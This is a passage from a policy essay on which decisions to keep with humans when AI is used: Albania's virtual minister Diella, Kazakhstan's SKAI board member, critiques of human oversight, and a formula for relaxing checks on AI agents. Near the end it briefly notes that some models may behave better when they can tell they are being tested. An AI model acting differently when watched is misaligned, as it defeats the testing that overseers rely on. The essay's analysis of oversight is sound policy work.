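A better general rule is to reserve for people whichever answer would, if wrong, hurt somebody who cannot easily contest or reverse it. This means refusals in health insurance and approvals in firearms licensing. When there is only one contract or job to give, choosing one candidate means refusing the others, so a machine that is only allowed to approve candidates still refuses people.

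### Albania's virtual minister

Public tenders are decisions of this kind, and Albania has gone further than any other country in handing them to AI, at least in name. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as the minister for public procurement. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that Diella began as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's portal for online services. Rama argued mainly that Diella would curb corruption, telling the *New York Times* that technology has no friends and accepts no coffee, as quoted in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). Diella's first address to parliament made the more modest claim that the system was "not here to replace people, but to help them", Fortune (2025) reported.

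Thirty-nine members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that concern the virtual minister, Diella. The Court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and announced its decision on 9 November. According to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), an Albanian news report, the Court found that Diella is a program for processing procurement data, with no legal capacity or rights of its own, and is neither a minister nor a ministry in the legal sense. It also found that the decrees created no new powers and had legal effect only for the prime minister. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

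On this reasoning, Diella cannot legally decide anything. A system without legal capacity cannot award or sign a contract, so an official or a public body has to. But the Court also concluded that the rules on who may be a minister, including those on incompatible functions, do not apply to Diella because it is not a minister. If officials simply sign whatever the system recommends, tenders would in practice be decided by software that is not subject to those rules. A bidder who wanted to rig a tender could try to influence the people who write its criteria or supply its data.

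Diella still has little track record in procurement. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, argues that the appointment came before the legal, institutional and technical foundations it needed were in place. In November 2026 the government presented a new model of centralised purchasing, in which AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will manage a virtual file for each business. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* adds that the system will appear in next year's budget for the first time. A second AI system, Gjoni, will join Diella.

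Rama has also changed the plan for checking the results. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that losing bidders will now be able to go through the whole process by hand. This is an improvement, because losing bidders have a strong incentive to look for mistakes, but it would be more useful if they could also have the award reversed. Rama still aims for a procurement process that runs entirely through AI, according to 24 Orë's *Rama* (2026).

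The actress Anila Bisha is also suing the government and Rama for 1 million euros over the use of her image as Diella's face. She had agreed to lend it to the assistant on e-Albania, but says she never agreed to its use for a minister. As of March 2026, a court in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella immediately but had allowed the main case to continue, Ta Nea reported.

### A board member without a signature

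On 26 September 2025 the government of Kazakhstan, as sole shareholder of the state fund Samruk-Kazyna, elected an AI system called SKAI to the fund's board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI as a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors" with voting rights. The board's powers include issuing bonds and buying or selling large stakes in companies.

It is doubtful that SKAI can lawfully vote. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that only a natural person may be a director under Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies. The fund replied to minority shareholders that a special law on the fund lets its shareholder elect the board. Ospanov answers that the special law establishes who elects directors but not who is eligible, so the general rule still applies. This seems the better reading, because the fund's reading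 would apparently also let the government elect another company as a director.

Somebody also has to fill in SKAI's absentee ballots. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* records that the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee vote, and SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings after its election. An absentee decision is valid only if enough ballots arrive in time. SKAI cannot sign a ballot, and directors may not delegate their functions, so a person who signs for the system may be breaking the law. If nobody signs, it is unclear whether SKAI counts towards the quorum.

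The board decides by simple majority, and at the end of 2025 it had seven human members and SKAI. If the people voted four to three for a bond issue and SKAI voted against it, the motion would tie and fail unless the chairman had a casting vote. Without a casting vote, SKAI could block a proposal that most of the people supported, but could not pass one that most of them opposed. SKAI would then have a weak veto, but could not be held accountable for using it.

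Ospanov advises investors to ask for written assurances that they will be compensated if a court annuls a decision because of SKAI's part in it. Giving SKAI a vote would hardly justify that risk, since the fund could get the same analysis without one. International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi made its AI system a board observer, which can follow the discussion and offer recommendations but has no vote.

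The fund has since described SKAI more cautiously. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists it as a member but not as one of the four independent directors. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a 2026 draft listing document for the state railway company, calls it "an additional member on a pilot basis". Its practical influence may still grow. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes a wider set of AI assistants that the fund is extending to its companies. The fund wants AI to support as many as 70% of decisions within two years. Laws on who may be a director don't limit how closely the human directors follow an AI's recommendations.

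### Green's objection to human oversight

In both countries, the official answer to worries about the machine is that people remain in charge. Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, regards this kind of reassurance as a danger in itself. In 2022 he published *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a study of 41 policies, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

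1. Policies allow governments to use flawed or controversial algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. They miss the algorithm's mistakes and sometimes overrule it when it is right.
3. So the oversight leaves the flaws in place, while making the system look acceptable and moving the blame from those who chose it to front-line staff.

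*Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, a FedScoop opinion piece about American federal agencies, similarly warns that a reviewer can meet the formal requirement while lacking the information, time or authority to challenge the system.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to justify using one for the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case and approve or reject it. If the overseers turn out to catch nothing, the agency would have to redesign the process or do without the algorithm, rather than let the algorithm decide alone.

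The second premise is too strong as a general claim. In the experiments on approving agents' actions, people stopped between 14% and 76% of the bad requests, depending partly on what they could see. But this range supports Green's proposal, since an agency cannot know where its overseers fall within it without testing them.

Testing overseers on rare or disputed mistakes is difficult, and the proposal also puts the burden of proof only on new systems. The officials an algorithm would assist may already be making worse mistakes, and most agencies have never measured those either. It would be fairer to test the existing and proposed processes on the same cases and adopt whichever does better.

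### The case for a human last word

Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic World News. Rama made a similar argument about Diella at the United Nations in September. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports him as saying that every decision with public impact must still have a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be held accountable behind it.

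These are mainly arguments from accountability, so evidence that people are poor at catching errors does not refute them. A judge who misses as many mistakes as a machine can still explain a sentence in open court, and voters or a higher court can respond. Green's evidence still weakens these arguments, because if the judge signs whatever the software recommends, she cannot meaningfully explain the sentence, and the defendant has not had a human judgment. Someone who wants a person to have the final say therefore has as much reason as Green to ask what that person does before deciding. The Pope seems to agree in part, since he added that many of the ethical principles are already known but the institutions to put them into practice are missing.

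Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He was worried that AI might reach a tipping point after which it improves itself without human direction. People can keep this kind of control without approving each action. A government could let an AI system process every tax return in the country while keeping the power to stop it, and having a clerk approve every return would not protect against a system that was rewriting itself. The agreement Burnham hopes to reach during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 would also cover independent checks and the disclosure of incidents, which could supply some of the evidence Green asks for.

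The Pope's list of life, freedom and force is more useful for deciding what to reserve. Decisions about these involve the gravest and least reversible losses, and they are where people most plausibly have a claim to a human judgment. But "oversight" is too weak a term for what these decisions require. For example, a commander who has two seconds to interrupt a weapon is overseeing it, but she may not have decided that anyone should die.

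### Relaxing checks as an agent proves reliable

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers and government safety institutes, takes a middle position. It accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long task, so they should decide at defined points, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. The company can relax these approvals only as the agent demonstrates that it is reliable. A companion report covers the management of agents.

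This is sensible for most of what a company's agents do, and it avoids wasting a clerk's attention on tidying folders. "Reversible" needs some care, because an institution can often reverse a decision whose effects the person affected cannot undo. A visa that arrives a month late is no use to somebody who applied to attend a funeral. The companion report also gives no figure for how reliable an agent has to be, and it acknowledges that governance lags behind how companies grant and adjust autonomy.

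A company can work out a figure for itself. Let f be the agent's failure rate, L the loss from one failure, d the share of failures that the human checker would catch and c the cost of one check. Dropping the check saves money when

f < c / (d × L).

Suppose checking an ordinary 300 euro payment costs 1 euro and the clerk catches 80% of failures. The company can stop checking if the agent fails less than once in 240 payments. For a 40,000 euro invoice with new bank details, where the check is a phone call that costs 10 euros, the company can stop if the agent fails less than once in 3,200 such invoices.

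If an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate is below about 3/n. The company therefore needs about 720 ordinary payments without a failure, which takes less than two days at 500 a day. It needs 9,600 changes of bank details, which would take nearly ten years at four a day. The vendor will have replaced the model many times by then, and a record applies only to the model, tools and instructions that produced it.

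The answer also depends on how good the human check is. If the clerk caught only 14% of failures, the company could drop the phone call at a failure rate below one in 560, because the call would catch so few of them. A company that has never tested its checkers cannot tell whether the check it is relaxing is valuable or worthless. If the check is worthless, repairing it may be better than removing it.

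Testing the agent with planted errors can shorten the wait. Suppose one change of bank details in 50 is fraudulent, and fraud is the only failure that matters. To fail less than once in 3,200 changes, the agent has to miss fewer than one fraud in 64. The company can be confident of that once the agent has caught about 190 planted frauds in a row, which takes an afternoon to test. But the company should keep the phone call to the supplier, because a good forgery looks exactly like a genuine email, and an agent that cannot make the call would fail a test that included good forgeries.

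A clean record can mislead in other ways:

- If people were checking the agent at the time, every harmful action they stopped has to count as a failure, even though no harm followed.
- Failures that nobody noticed are missing from it, which matters most for hidden losses such as wrongly rejected job applicants.
- Some models can tell when they are being tested, and may behave better then.
- Thieves may not try until they learn that the company has relaxed its checks.

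A company should relax human approval requirements in steps, starting with actions it can undo, and cap the sum that an unchecked agent can move in a day. It should keep auditing a random sample of the agent's actions, and restore the approvals automatically after a serious failure or a change of model. It cannot restore them if it has dismissed the clerks who gave them, or left those clerks without practice for two years.

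A perfect record removes only the objection that an agent is not competent to decide. An agent that had processed a million benefit claims without a mistake would still need an official who is accountable for its decisions, though she would not have to read each claim. And if a court owes defendants a human judgment before it sends them to prison, an agent should not pass sentence however good its record is. Prison sentences, the removal of children from their parents and decisions to kill should stay with people because those affected are owed a human judgment, even if people decide somewhat less accurately. The state then has to give those people enough time to make a judgment, and it could free some of that time by letting agents handle parking fines.
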